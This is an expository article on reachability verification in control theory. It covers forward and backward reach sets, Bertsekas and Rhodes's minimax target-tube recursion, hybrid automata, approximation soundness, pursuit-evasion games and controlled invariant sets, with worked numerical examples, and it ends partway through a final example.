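# Reachability verification: from minimax games and hybrid automata to neural networks

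## What reachability verification asks

Reachability verification is a family of methods in control engineering and computer science for working out which states a system can reach, and which states a controller can force it into or keep it out of. The methods cover all permitted behaviours at once, whereas a simulation follows one at a time. People apply them to thermostats, collision avoidance between vehicles and, more recently, robots steered by neural networks.

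Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A vehicle in the plane always moves right at speed 1 and can steer up or down at any speed up to 1. It starts somewhere in the box from 0 to 2 horizontally and −2 to 2 vertically. An obstacle fills the box from 5 to 7 horizontally and the same heights. The problem is to determine whether the vehicle can ever hit the obstacle.

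The vehicle hits the obstacle if it drives straight along the centreline, but it can avoid a crash from anywhere in the starting box. The worst starting point is (2, 0), three time units short of the obstacle. A vehicle that steers hard to one side from there is 3 units off the centreline when it draws level with the obstacle, which extends only 2 units to each side. Suppose an engineer instead installs a gentler rule, under which the vehicle drifts away from the centreline at a speed equal to its current distance from it, up to a limit of 1. A vehicle that starts exactly on the centreline never leaves it, and one that starts very close doesn't get far enough away in time. About 3 percent of the starting box leads to a crash under this rule, so an engineer who tried twenty random starting points would see no crashes slightly more often than not.

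More runs would improve the odds of finding an unsafe trajectory, but no finite number covers a continuum of starting points and steering signals. A single unsafe run disproves safety, and Mitchell notes that simulation is the usual way to disprove it, but a proof of safety has to account for every trajectory. In *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) criticize industrial practice for the same reason, since it relies mostly on simulation and testing, which are useful for finding faults but give no formal guarantee.

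### States, inputs and sets

The *state* of a system is the list of values that, together with future inputs, fixes how the system evolves. Two coordinates are enough for the vehicle above; a heavier one with momentum would need its velocities as well. The *dynamics* are the rule that carries the system from one state to the next. For discrete time steps, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, write the rule as

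$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k) + g_k(w_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$. The *control* $u_k$ is the input that the controller picks from a permitted set $U_k$, and the *disturbance* $w_k$ is the input that nature or an opponent picks from a bounded set $W_k$. In continuous time, a differential equation serves the same purpose. Bertsekas and Rhodes assign no probabilities to the disturbance. The controller knows only $W_k$, so a guarantee must hold for the worst disturbance in that set, however unlikely. They had in mind problems such as spacecraft re-entry and keeping a chemical process out of a critical region.

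The *initial set* $X_0$ contains the states in which the system may start. The *target set* contains the states it should reach, and the *unsafe set* contains the states it must avoid. Usage varies, and Mitchell also calls the unsafe set a target.

A program can only work with sets that have a finite description. A *polyhedron* is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, $Ax \le b$. A *box* is the special case in which each variable lies between two fixed numbers, so $2n$ numbers describe a box in $n$ dimensions. Boxes are easy to store and compute with, but they are often a poor fit for the sets they approximate.

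A *feedforward neural network* computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. For a ReLU (rectified linear unit) that function is $\max(0, z)$: positive numbers pass through and negative ones become zero. The gentle steering rule above is in fact a network with two ReLUs,

$$u = \max(0,\, y+1) - \max(0,\, y-1) - 1,$$

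where $y$ is the height above the centreline. It has one linear formula for $y$ below −1, another between −1 and 1, and a third above 1. Larger ReLU networks behave the same way in more dimensions, with a separate linear formula on each of a great many polyhedra, which is why methods built for polyhedra carry over to them.

### Forward, backward, and through time

A forward computation starts from the initial set and finds the states that the dynamics can reach from it. With arbitrary steering, the vehicles can be anywhere in the box from $t$ to $t+2$ horizontally and from $-2-t$ to $2+t$ vertically after $t$ time units. A backward computation starts from the unsafe set and finds the states that lead into it. For the vehicle, the states from which no steering avoids a crash form a triangle in front of the obstacle, with its tip at (3, 0). The initial box extends horizontally only to 2, so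 every vehicle in it can avoid a crash. If the obstacle were twice as tall, from −4 to 4, the tip would be at (1, 0), inside the initial box.

Forward and backward sets suit different purposes. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for specifying and checking what learned robot controllers do. It recommends the forward set for verifying a whole system from one chosen worst-case initial set. A backward set gives a robot a map of safe and unsafe states, whatever state it is in.

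There is also the matter of time. Mitchell separates the *reach set*, the states that trajectories occupy at exactly one moment, from the *reach tube*, all the states they pass through up to that moment. By time 8 every vehicle is beyond the obstacle, including the ones that drove through it, so a reach set at time 8 is useless as evidence of safety. (The *target tube* of Bertsekas and Rhodes is something else: a sequence of sets, one per time step, which someone prescribes in advance and in which the state must lie at each step.)

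The tube is the union of the reach sets for what Mitchell calls *maximal* reachability, where a state counts if some input leads to it. It may not be for *minimal* reachability, where a state counts only if every input leads to it. Suppose a car cannot stop but may choose any speed between 1 and 2, and a thin wall crosses the road ahead. For any single moment, the driver can avoid being inside the wall at that moment. But the car must hit the wall at some point, so the wall's position is in the tube but in none of the reach sets.

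If the dynamics can be reversed, an algorithm for one direction also works for the other, because going backward from a set is the same as going forward under the reversed dynamics. But Mitchell warns that backward calculations are more prone to numerical problems. In a strongly stable system, trajectories that converge forward in time diverge in reverse, so small errors grow.

### Two meanings of "reachable"

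Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995), in *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, study systems that mix continuous change with sudden switches, a thermostat being the standard case. A run is one permitted history of such a system. They call a state reachable from another if some run leads from the one to the other. For a set $I$ of initial states this gives

$$\sigma' \text{ is reachable from } I \iff \exists\, \sigma \in I \;\; \exists \text{ a run from } \sigma \text{ to } \sigma'.$$

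This definition covers every possible behavior of the system, with no controller choosing among them. Safety is the negation of reachability, in that a condition is an invariant property of the system exactly when no state that violates it is reachable from an initial state.

Bertsekas and Rhodes use the same word for a controller's guarantee. The target set $X_N$ is reachable at time $N$ from $X_0$ if

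$$\exists\, \mu \;\; \forall x_0 \in X_0 \;\; \forall w_0 \in W_0, \dots, w_{N-1} \in W_{N-1}: \quad x_N \in X_N, \qquad \text{where } u_k = \mu(x_k, k).$$

The feedback law $\mu$ chooses each control based on the current state and time. The controller can therefore respond to a gust once it has changed the state, but cannot predict the next one. A recursion backward from the target set answers the reachability question.

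The original obstacle is reachable in the 1995 sense, because one run goes straight into it. The 1971 question is whether some steering law keeps every vehicle clear of it, and one does. With a crosswind of up to 0.5, however, a vehicle at (2, 0) that steers hard to one side against the wind gains only 1.5 units of height before it draws level with the obstacle, so there is no longer a guarantee that every vehicle stays clear.

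The question changes again when the controller is a neural network, because the network fixes the steering law. The $\exists\, \mu$ disappears, and only the initial state and the disturbance remain free. Verification is then the 1995 question applied to the combined system. The gentle two-ReLU rule fails this verification, even though a safe law exists for the same vehicle and obstacle.

The order of the quantifiers matters as much as their kind. Mitchell tests whether a minimal *forward* tube could show that safe steering exists, and it errs in both directions. If the vehicles start in a taller box, from −4 to 4, with the original obstacle, the forward tube tapers to a point at (6, 0) and overlaps the obstacle, although every vehicle can escape. If they start in the original box with the taller obstacle, the tube ends at 4, short of the obstacle at 5, although the vehicle at (2, 0) cannot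 avoid a collision. These errors arise because the forward tube fixes the steering signal before the starting point, so it marks places that *some* vehicle will occupy under any common signal. A driver needs to choose the signal for a given starting point. The minimal backward tube uses that order, and Mitchell proves that it gives the correct answer for a single input.

The shared vocabulary has caused practical confusion. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, observes that "reachability" is used for systems with no inputs, one input or two opposed inputs, and proposes the label "robust controlled" for the last case. These problems differ greatly in difficulty. He cites a calculation with a billion state variables for a linear system without inputs, while his example of progress with opposed inputs, also linear, has twelve.

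### What an approximate set proves

Programs can rarely compute exact reachable sets. Althoff and colleagues point out that for many classes of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a state is reachable. Even where one can, the exact set may be too complicated to store. Programs therefore compute an *over-approximation*, which contains the true set and perhaps more, or an *under-approximation*, which lies inside it. Which one is useful depends on the question.

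| Computed set | Finding | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation of the states that some behaviour can reach | Misses the unsafe set | Safe |
| | Overlaps the unsafe set | Undecided |
| Under-approximation of the states that some behaviour can reach | Overlaps the unsafe set | Unsafe |
| | Misses the unsafe set | Undecided |
| Under-approximation of the states from which a controller can guarantee the target | Contains the whole initial set | Guarantee holds |
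| | Leaves out some initial state | Undecided |
| Over-approximation of the states from which a controller can guarantee the target | Leaves out some initial state | No guarantee exists |
| | Contains the whole initial set | Undecided |

A check can return "undecided" even when every vehicle can escape. For the taller obstacle, suppose a program encloses all the doomed states, including the obstacle itself, in the smallest box that holds them, which runs from 1 to 7 across and −4 to 4 in height. Vehicles that start between heights 1.5 and 2 can all escape, but their starting strip overlaps the box, so the result is "undecided". The overlap occurs in the corners of the box, which contain no doomed states. A tighter shape would avoid it, and five linear inequalities describe the true region exactly.

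Bertsekas and Rhodes encountered the same problem from the controller's side. They fit ellipsoids inside the sets from which the controller can win, because an ellipsoid takes few numbers to describe and leads to a simple linear control law. Sometimes no ellipsoid fits and the algorithm breaks down, but they note that the original target tube may still be reachable. They suggest starting again with a larger target tube, which weakens the guarantee.

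As a rule of thumb, a reachability method should compute an outer approximation when the aim is to avoid a region and an inner approximation when the aim is to reach one, so that any error is conservative. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) does this for backward computation over a time interval. It provides an outer approximation of the minimal set for avoidance and an inner approximation of the maximal set for reaching a goal. All its algorithms scale polynomially with the number of state variables.

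A verifier is *sound* if it never labels an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if it always determines whether a system is safe. A verifier that over-approximates the reachable set and reports "safe" only when this larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe region is sound, but it is incomplete if it can raise false alarms. Falsification instead searches for an unsafe run. Manganaris and colleagues say it needs fewer assumptions and scales better to realistic robots, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the system is safe.

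Soundness also holds only with respect to a model. If the model assumes a crosswind of at most 0.5 and the real crosswind reaches 0.6, the vehicle may still crash even though the theorem is true of the model. Althoff and colleagues therefore include conformance checking among the tasks that reachability analysis has to support. Conformance checking compares recorded behaviour of the real system with the behaviour the model permits.

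### Where the two lines came from

The 1971 paper grew out of work on uncertainty without probabilities. Hans Witsenhausen wrote a report on minimax control of uncertain systems at the Electronic Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1966, and Bertsekas and Rhodes worked at the same laboratory. In 1968, Fred Schweppe, who also taught at MIT, published a method for estimating a system's state when the errors are "unknown but bounded". The method tracks, over time, the set of all states that fit the measurements so far. Michel Delfour and Sanjoy Mitter studied the reachability of target sets in 1969 for open-loop controls, which the controller fixes in advance. Bertsekas and Rhodes studied the closed-loop problem, where the controller observes the state and responds. Witsenhausen had already covered parts of this problem in a more general framework.

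Alur and his eight co-authors came from program verification. Research on model checking, which automatically and exhaustively checks a finite-state system against a requirement, began in the early 1980s. By about 1990, computer scientists were extending it to timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks that all run at the same rate. The 1995 paper allows variables that change at other rates, and uses a technique from program analysis to bound the values they can take. Its stated aim is to show that standard program-analysis techniques can be adapted to systems with continuous variables. According to Althoff and colleagues, tools that could handle nontrivial continuous dynamics followed in the early 2000s.

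Manganaris and colleagues cite Bertsekas and Rhodes together with Alur and colleagues when they introduce reachability analysis for continuous and hybrid systems. The pairing makes sense because the two papers share operations on sets. It is weak evidence that they share an origin, since Bertsekas and Rhodes build on Witsenhausen and Schweppe, while Alur and colleagues present their model as a generalisation of timed automata.

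## Reaching a target against a worst-case opponent

Bertsekas and Rhodes determine whether a controller can guarantee reaching a target by working backward from the target, one time step at a time. They describe the problem as a game between the Controller and an opponent called Nature. Nature picks the initial state $x_0$, the Controller picks the control $u_0$, Nature picks the disturbance $w_0$, the Controller picks $u_1$, and so on until Nature picks $w_{N-1}$. Each player knows every earlier move. The game is a convenient way to find the worst disturbance sequence, and it doesn't assume that a disturbance such as wind is actually hostile.

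### The backward recursion

Suppose one step is left. The Controller's choice takes the system from $x_{N-1}$ to the point $f_{N-1}(x_{N-1}, u_{N-1})$, and then Nature pushes it by $g_{N-1}(w_{N-1})$. The Controller has no say in that last push, so it has to aim at a point from which no permitted push leads out of the target. The set of these points is the *effective target set*,

$$E_N = \{\, z : z + g_{N-1}(w) \in X_N \text{ for all } w \in W_{N-1} \,\}.$$

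The states from which the Controller can aim into it form the *updated target set*,

$$T_{N-1} = \{\, x : f_{N-1}(x,u) \in E_N \text{ for some } u \in U_{N-1} \,\}.$$

With one step left, the Controller can guarantee the target exactly when the state is in $T_{N-1}$. With two steps left, it only has to guarantee arrival in $T_{N-1}$, which is the same problem with a new target. The general recursion starts from $T_N = X_N$ and repeats the two operations:

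$$E_{k+1} = \{\, z : z + g_k(w) \in T_{k+1} \ \ \forall w \in W_k \,\}, \qquad T_k = \{\, x : \exists\, u \in U_k \text{ with } f_k(x,u) \in E_{k+1} \,\}.$$

$T_k$ is a *predecessor set* of $T_{k+1}$, meaning a set of states from which the system can enter $T_{k+1}$ in one step. The literature has several kinds of predecessor set. In this one, each state must have some control that takes the system into $T_{k+1}$ under every disturbance.

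Proposition 1 of the 1971 paper is that the target set $X_N$ is reachable from $X_0$ if and only if $X_0$ lies inside $T_0$. The condition is sufficient because, from any state in $T_k$, the Controller can choose a control that puts $f_k(x_k,u_k)$ inside $E_{k+1}$, and every disturbance then leaves $x_{k+1}$ in $T_{k+1}$. Repeating this at each step brings the state to $T_N$, which is the target. The condition is necessary because, from a state outside $T_k$, every control leaves $f_k(x_k,u_k)$ outside $E_{k+1}$, so Nature can choose a disturbance that carries $x_{k+1}$ outside $T_{k+1}$. If Nature does this at every step, the final state misses the target.

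Because the condition is both necessary and sufficient, no controller can guarantee reaching the target from a state outside $T_0$, even if it uses the whole history of the game. Nature's strategy works against any controller that cannot foresee the next disturbance. The sets may also be empty, in which case the target is not reachable from any state.

A target tube adds a requirement at each intermediate step. The state $x_{N-1}$ must now be in the prescribed set $X_{N-1}$, and it must also be a state from which the Controller can guarantee $X_N$. Bertsekas and Rhodes therefore intersect the two sets and obtain a *modified target set*, $X^*_{N-1} = T_{N-1} \cap X_{N-1}$. This turns a tube of $N$ sets into a tube of $N-1$ sets with a smaller last set, and they repeat the step until they reach time 0. In full, with $X^*_N = X_N$,

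$$E^*_{k+1} = \{\, z : z + g_k(w) \in X^*_{k+1} \ \ \forall w \in W_k \,\},$$
$$T^*_k = \{\, x : \exists\, u \in U_k \text{ with } f_k(x,u) \in E^*_{k+1} \,\}, \qquad X^*_k = T^*_k \cap X_k.$$

By Proposition 2, the tube is reachable from $X_0$ if and only if $X_0$ lies inside $T^*_0$. The proof is the same, except that when Nature wins, it may force only part of the trajectory out of the tube.

The intersection has to take place inside the recursion. Checking that the Controller can guarantee each $X_k$ separately is not enough, because the control that guarantees one set may make it impossible to guarantee the next, as with the driver who cannot stop before a thin wall.

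### A system that doubles its error

Take the one-dimensional system

$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 1,$$

and require $|x_k| \le 1$ at every step. Without control, the distance from zero doubles each time, so the Controller has to keep pulling the state back. Let the disturbance be at most 0.5 in either direction.

If the state must be within $h$ of zero at the next step, the Controller has to aim within $h - 0.5$ of zero. It can shift the state by up to 1, so it succeeds whenever $|2x| \le h - 0.5 + 1$. The half-width of the set one step earlier is therefore $(h + 0.5)/2$. Starting from 1 and going backward, the half-widths are 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. For the Controller to keep the state in the tube for three steps, the state must start within 0.5625 of zero, although the tube extends to 1.

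Now let the disturbance be as large as 0.6. The same reasoning gives a half-width of $(h+0.4)/2$, which is 0.7 one step back and 0.55 two steps back. The third step back fails because the target now extends only 0.55 on each side, so wherever the Controller aims, some disturbance can push the state outside it. The effective set is therefore empty, and the Controller has a guarantee for two steps but not for three, even if the system starts at exactly zero.

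The intersection removes nothing here, because each set is already narrower than the prescribed one. It would matter with a stronger control. For $|u| \le 2$ and $|w| \le 0.5$, the first step back gives a half-width of 1.25, which the intersection cuts to 1. A system at 1.2 could return within bounds at the next step, but it is out of bounds now. The state 1.2 could still be a starting point, since the tube prescribes nothing until step 1.

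### A set of permitted controls

The recursion produces more than a yes or no. At time $k$ and state $x$, the Controller may use any control in

$$\{\, u \in U_k : f_k(x,u) \in E^*_{k+1} \,\}.$$

In the example with disturbances up to 0.5 and one step left, a controller at 0 may choose any value from −0.5 to 0.5. At 0.7 it must choose a value from −1 to −0.9, and at 0.75 only −1 works. Any rule that picks from these sets achieves the target. The sets $E^*_k$ and $X^*_k$ don't depend on what happens during operation, so a computer can calculate and store them in advance.

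Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, a sequel on unlimited horizons, regards this freedom as a partial remedy for a weakness of the approach. A target tube treats a state at the centre and a state just inside the boundary as equally good, which may be undesirable, whereas ordinary regulation theory penalises deviations from a reference point according to their size. But because the solution is a collection of control laws, the designer can often choose one that has another merit, such as being linear or tending to keep the state near the centre.

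The recursion is also a special case of *dynamic programming*, which finds the best achievable cost from each state by working backward from the final time. *Dynamic Programming Lecture #6*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general worst-case form: the cost of a policy is the largest total cost that any disturbance sequence can produce, and the controller looks for the policy that makes this as small as possible. To recover Proposition 1, charge nothing during the game, 0 for ending in the target and 1 for missing it. The best guaranteed cost from state $x$ at time $k$ is then

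$$J_k(x) = \min_{u \in U_k} \ \max_{w \in W_k} \ J_{k+1}\big(f_k(x,u) + g_k(w)\big).$$

Every value of $J$ is 0 or 1. The maximum over $w$ is 0 only if every disturbance leads to 0, and the minimum over $u$ is 0 if some control achieves that. So $J_k(x) = 0$ exactly when $x$ is in $T_k$. For a tube, the cost also becomes 1 as soon as the state leaves a prescribed set. (Bertsekas, in the sequel, suggests infinity instead of 1, which makes no difference to the sets.)

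Witsenhausen had already given a worst-case dynamic programming algorithm, and Bertsekas and Rhodes describe their result as a geometric solution of it. They prefer to reason about the sets directly. This has a practical advantage because describing a set may take only a short list of linear inequalities, while a general cost function needs a value at every state.

### Who moves first

The Controller in this game commits to $u_k$ before Nature chooses $w_k$. If it could see $w_k$ first, the updated set would be

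$$T'_k = \{\, x : \forall w \in W_k \ \ \exists\, u \in U_k \text{ with } f_k(x,u) + g_k(w) \in T'_{k+1} \,\}.$$

Each state in $T_k$ is also in $T'_k$, because a control that works against every disturbance works against the one the Controller happens to see. The converse is false. In the doubling example with disturbances up to 0.6, a Controller that sees $w$ needs only $|2x + w| \le h + 1$, which holds for every $w$ when $|x| \le (h+0.4)/2$. This is the earlier formula without the condition that the target be at least as wide as the range of disturbances.

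| Steps left | Push up to 0.5, control first | Push up to 0.6, control first | Push up to 0.6, push first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | none | 0.475 |

The entries are half-widths of the set of winning states. In the last column they fall toward 0.4 but never below it. A controller that observes the push can hold the state within 0.4 of zero indefinitely. From 0.4, the worst push would carry the state to 1.4, and a control of −1 brings it back to 0.4.

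*Max–Min Optimal Control of Constrained Discrete-time Systems* (Barić, Raković and colleagues, 2008) studies this second order of moves. For linear systems, its recursion widens the target by what the control can do and then shrinks the result by the disturbance. Bertsekas and Rhodes's 1971 recursion applies the same two steps in the opposite order, and shrinking first can leave an empty set.

The contrast is starker in their scalar example, $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$, where the control is at most 3 in magnitude, the disturbance is at most 2, and the target is the interval from −1 to 1. If the controller sees the disturbance before acting, it can move at least 1 unit closer to the target per step, so it reaches the target from anywhere between −10 and 10 in at most nine steps. Without that information, the target isn't reachable from any state, because it is narrower than the disturbance's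 range.

Whether a controller can see the disturbance depends on the application. A controller usually gets no warning of a gust of wind, but a warehouse may know today's orders before it restocks. Barić and colleagues compare the two cases on a four-stage supply chain in which both customer demand and the firm's order lie between 0 and 8 units per period. The best rule for a firm that cannot see current demand is to order 32 units minus everything already in the chain, or nothing if that is negative. For a firm that can see it, the 32 becomes 24 plus current demand. The uninformed firm in effect assumes demand is always at its maximum of 8. In a simulation with random demand, the informed rule cut average cost by about 15 percent.

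### Pursuit and evasion

The order of moves is central when the disturbance is an actual opponent. Bertsekas and Rhodes consider a linear system in which an evader chooses $u$ and a pursuer chooses $w$. The evader must keep the state inside an *escape tube* at every step, and the pursuer wins if the state leaves even once. With two vehicles, for example, the state describes the motion of both, and the escape tube contains the states in which they are farther apart than some capture distance.

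Escape is certain if the evader can win while moving first at each step, with the pursuer replying. This is the target tube problem, which Proposition 2 solves. Capture is certain only if the pursuer can win while moving first, with the evader replying. In that case the evader's recursion is the more favourable $T'$, extended to tubes in the same way, which gives larger sets of states from which the evader can escape. The pursuer can guarantee capture only from states outside these larger sets. Neither outcome is certain from states that are in the larger sets but not in those of Proposition 2.

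In the doubling example, suppose the evader tries to keep $|x| \le 1$ for three steps against pushes of up to 0.6. Escape isn't certain from any state. Capture is certain from every state farther than 0.475 from zero, and in the remaining states whoever moves second wins. At zero, an evader who sees the push cancels it. An evader who commits first, say to $u = 0$, ends up at 0.6 after a full push. Even if it then pulls back as hard as it can, further full pushes move it to 0.8 and then to 1.2. Committing to any other control at zero helps the pursuer, who can push in the same direction.

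The sets also give how long capture takes. A state at 0.6 is inside the set for one remaining step, which has half-width 0.7, but outside the set for two, which has half-width 0.55. The pursuer therefore needs two steps to guarantee capture from 0.6, and three from 0.5.

If the evader's payoff is 1 for escape and 0 for capture, then in the middle region it gets 0 when it moves first and 1 when it moves second. The game therefore has no *saddle point in pure strategies*, meaning a pair of definite plans that neither player would want to abandon. The usual response is to let the players choose at random, which replaces the guarantee with a probability. Bertsekas and Rhodes mention this approach but don't pursue it.

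How much the order of moves matters depends on how long a step lasts. In the two-car pursuit game that Mitchell proposes as a benchmark, time is continuous and no term of the dynamics contains both players' inputs. Each player's best input at any instant then doesn't depend on the other's input at that instant, so knowing it is no advantage. The doubling example also keeps the inputs in separate terms, but the order decides that game because the player who moves first cannot revise the choice until the next step. Mitchell warns against assuming, even in continuous time, that the evader's winning region is exactly the complement of the pursuer's, because the behaviour at the boundary is delicate.

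### When the controller sees only noisy measurements

So far the Controller has known the state exactly. Bertsekas and Rhodes also treat linear systems with convex sets where the Controller receives only measurements $z_k = C_k x_k + v_k$, with an unknown error $v_k$ from a bounded set. Dynamic programming still solves this problem in principle, but they point out that the solution has all the complications of *dual control*, where an input both steers the system and affects what the Controller will learn about it. They instead use a simpler method that gives a weaker result.

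The first ingredient is an estimator from a companion paper. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *Recursive state estimation for a set-membership description of uncertainty*, estimate the state of a linear system when all they know about the errors is the set that contains them. The exact set of states that fit the measurements is hard to describe, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid,

$$\{\, x : (x - \hat x_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (x - \hat x_k) \le 1 - \delta_k^2 \,\}.$$

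The centre $\hat x_k$ is the estimate, which the controller updates with each measurement. The matrix $\Sigma_k$ fixes the shape and can be computed beforehand. The number $\delta_k^2$ grows when a measurement is far from its predicted value, and this makes the ellipsoid smaller. The formulas have the same form as a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for random errors, but involve no probabilities.

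To design the controller, Bertsekas and Rhodes take the largest ellipsoid that can occur, with $\delta_k = 0$. Moved to the origin, it is a known set $S_k$ that contains every possible estimation error. They then transfer the whole problem from the state to the estimate. If $\hat x_k$ lies in the shrunken target

$$\hat X_k = \{\, z : z + s \in X_k \text{ for all } s \in S_k \,\},$$

the true state must lie in $X_k$. The estimate follows its own equation,

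$$\hat x_{k+1} = A_k \hat x_k + B_k u_k + d_k,$$

where $d_k$ lumps together the current estimation error, the disturbance and the next measurement error, and lies in a known set. The controller always knows its own estimate, so this is a target tube problem with perfect information, and the recursion of Proposition 2 applies to it. If the initial estimate passes, the original tube is reachable.

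If it fails, the question remains open, and the doubling example shows why. Suppose the disturbance is at most 0.5, each measurement of $x$ is off by at most 0.1, and the initial state is within 0.1 of zero. The simplest estimator uses each measurement as the estimate. The estimate must then stay within 0.9 of zero. Its lumped disturbance can be as large as 0.8, which is twice the current error of 0.1, plus 0.5, plus the next error of 0.1. One step back, the half-width is $(0.9 - 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.55$. This is less than 0.8, so the recursion stops and the method gives no guarantee for two steps.

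Yet a control law that works does exist. It applies no control at first, so the state cannot exceed 0.7. At the next step it applies minus twice the measurement, capped at ±1, which keeps the final state within 0.9 of zero. The method misses this control law because it counts the same measurement error twice, once when it narrows the target from 1 to 0.9 and again in the lumped disturbance, as though the two errors could differ.

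Bertsekas and Rhodes identify this source of loss. They let the estimation error be any vector in $S_k$, although the errors that can occur form a smaller set that depends on past disturbances. The ellipsoid adds further loss, since the controller could in principle compute a smaller set of possible states. Bertsekas and Rhodes expect that sharper conditions exist but would require too much computation during operation to be practical.

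The same paper links estimation and control. To estimate the set of possible states, one carries a set forward through the dynamics, adds the effect of the unknown input, and intersects the result with the states that fit the new measurement. To compute a target tube without disturbances, one carries a set backward, adds the effect of the control, and intersects the result with the prescribed set. If one system is the time-reversed counterpart of the other and all the measurements are zero, the two calculations give identical sets, so an algorithm for one problem can also solve the other.

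Two years later, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973) returned to the general problem in *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*. They looked for a summary of all past measurements and controls that is enough to choose the best next control, and called it a sufficiently informative function, by analogy with the sufficient statistics of probability theory. In the scalar example, the interval of states that fit the measurements so far would be enough. The best controller then splits into an estimator, which updates the summary, and an actuator, which turns it into a control.

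Later authors usually call such a summary an *information state*. Baras and Patel (1998), in *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, use one to separate estimation from control in nonlinear systems with bounded noise. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) and *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) both cite the 1973 work as a predecessor. The 2024 paper states without qualification that the optimal controller splits into an estimator and an actuator. Bertsekas and Rhodes were more careful in the original work, giving conditions for the split and saying that it makes computation easier only for a limited class of problems.

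### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An obvious objection to worst-case analysis is that the worst case rarely happens. For the doubling system with pushes of up to 0.6, a start at zero and three steps to survive, the recursion finds no guarantee. But if the pushes are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.6 and 0.6, a controller that applies $-2x$, limited to ±1, fails about once in 5,000 attempts. An engineer might well accept that risk, and the worst-case analysis doesn't show that it is small.

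The figure of one in 5,000 depends on the pushes being independent, however. If the wind blows steadily in one direction at 0.6, the same controller goes to 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 and fails every time. Bertsekas and Rhodes call their viewpoint pessimistic and recommend it when a set of possible disturbances is easier to obtain than a probability distribution, or when the system must meet its tolerances with certainty. *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, course notes from MIT, gives a similar defence of robust control, the branch of control theory that seeks worst-case guarantees. Its proponents need not be pessimists, but they doubt that anyone can model the true distribution of the randomness a machine will meet.

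This is a good reason not to trust a convenient distribution, but somebody still has to use judgment to choose the bounds. In the doubling example, raising the bound from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the three-step answer from a sizable interval of starting states to none. An engineer who raises the bound to be safe may therefore lose the guarantee, while one who lowers it to get a guarantee risks assuming a bound that is too small.

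The probabilistic version of the problem has a weaker requirement. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018) defines a set of states from which some controller keeps the system in the tube with at least a chosen probability. The paper also uses the worst-case set of 1971, which researchers in model predictive control, where a controller replans over a short horizon at every step, call the robust controllable set. Later papers that cite Bertsekas and Rhodes apply such ideas to problems including supply chains, harvesting and epidemic control.

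The two versions can be combined. Suppose that pushes on the doubling system are independent and have no firm limit, but each stays within 0.5 with probability 0.99. Three pushes in a row then all stay within 0.5 with probability about 0.97. If the system starts within 0.5625 of zero and the controller follows the worst-case rule, it therefore survives three steps with at least that probability, whatever the rest of the distribution. The true probability may be higher, because many larger pushes would do no harm.

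## Staying safe indefinitely, and computing the sets

The recursion of Bertsekas and Rhodes gives guarantees for a fixed number of steps, but many systems have no natural last step. A chemical process, for example, may have to stay out of a critical region for as long as it runs. In his 1972 sequel, Bertsekas worked out when a controller can keep the state in a region forever, and whether the sets for 1, 2, 3 and more steps converge to the set of states from which it can do so.

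### Sets that a controller can hold forever

Suppose the dynamics, the permitted controls and the bounds on the disturbance are the same at every step. For any region $Z$, define

$$R(Z) = \{\, x \in Z : \exists\, u \in U \text{ with } f(x,u,w) \in Z \ \ \forall w \in W \,\}.$$

These are the states of $Z$ that the controller can keep in $Z$ for one more step. Applying $R$ repeatedly to a region $X$ is the target-tube recursion with the same prescribed set at every step. $R^n(X)$ contains the states of $X$ from which the controller can guarantee $n$ further steps in $X$.

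A controller can keep the system in $X$ forever from every starting state in $X$ exactly when $R(X) = X$. If the equation holds, the controller can repeat the one-step guarantee indefinitely. Otherwise, there is some state in $X$ from which Nature can force the system out at the next step. Bertsekas called such a set $X$ with $R(X) = X$ *strongly reachable*. The usual name today is *controlled invariant*, or *robust control invariant* when there is a disturbance.

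Most regions are not controlled invariant, but part of a region may be. Let $R^*(X)$ be the set of states from which some control law, possibly one that changes over time, keeps the state in $X$ forever. Bertsekas proved that $R^*(X)$, when it isn't empty, is itself controlled invariant and contains every other controlled invariant subset of $X$. To see why it is controlled invariant, take a state $x$ in $R^*(X)$ and the first control of a law that works from there. Every state Nature can then push the system to must also be in $R^*(X)$, since the rest of the law keeps the state in $X$ from then on. So the first control keeps the state in $R^*(X)$, and the controller can use it whenever the state is $x$. Therefore, if any law can keep the state in $X$ forever, a time-invariant law, which depends only on the current state, can do it too.

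### Safe for any number of steps, but not forever

The sets $R^n(X)$ shrink or stay the same as $n$ increases. Every state in $R^*(X)$ belongs to all of them, but their intersection can also contain states outside $R^*(X)$, so intersecting them does not always compute $R^*(X)$ exactly.

Take the doubling system without a disturbance, and let the control be any positive number up to 1:

$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, \qquad 0 < u_k \le 1, \qquad X = [0, 1].$$

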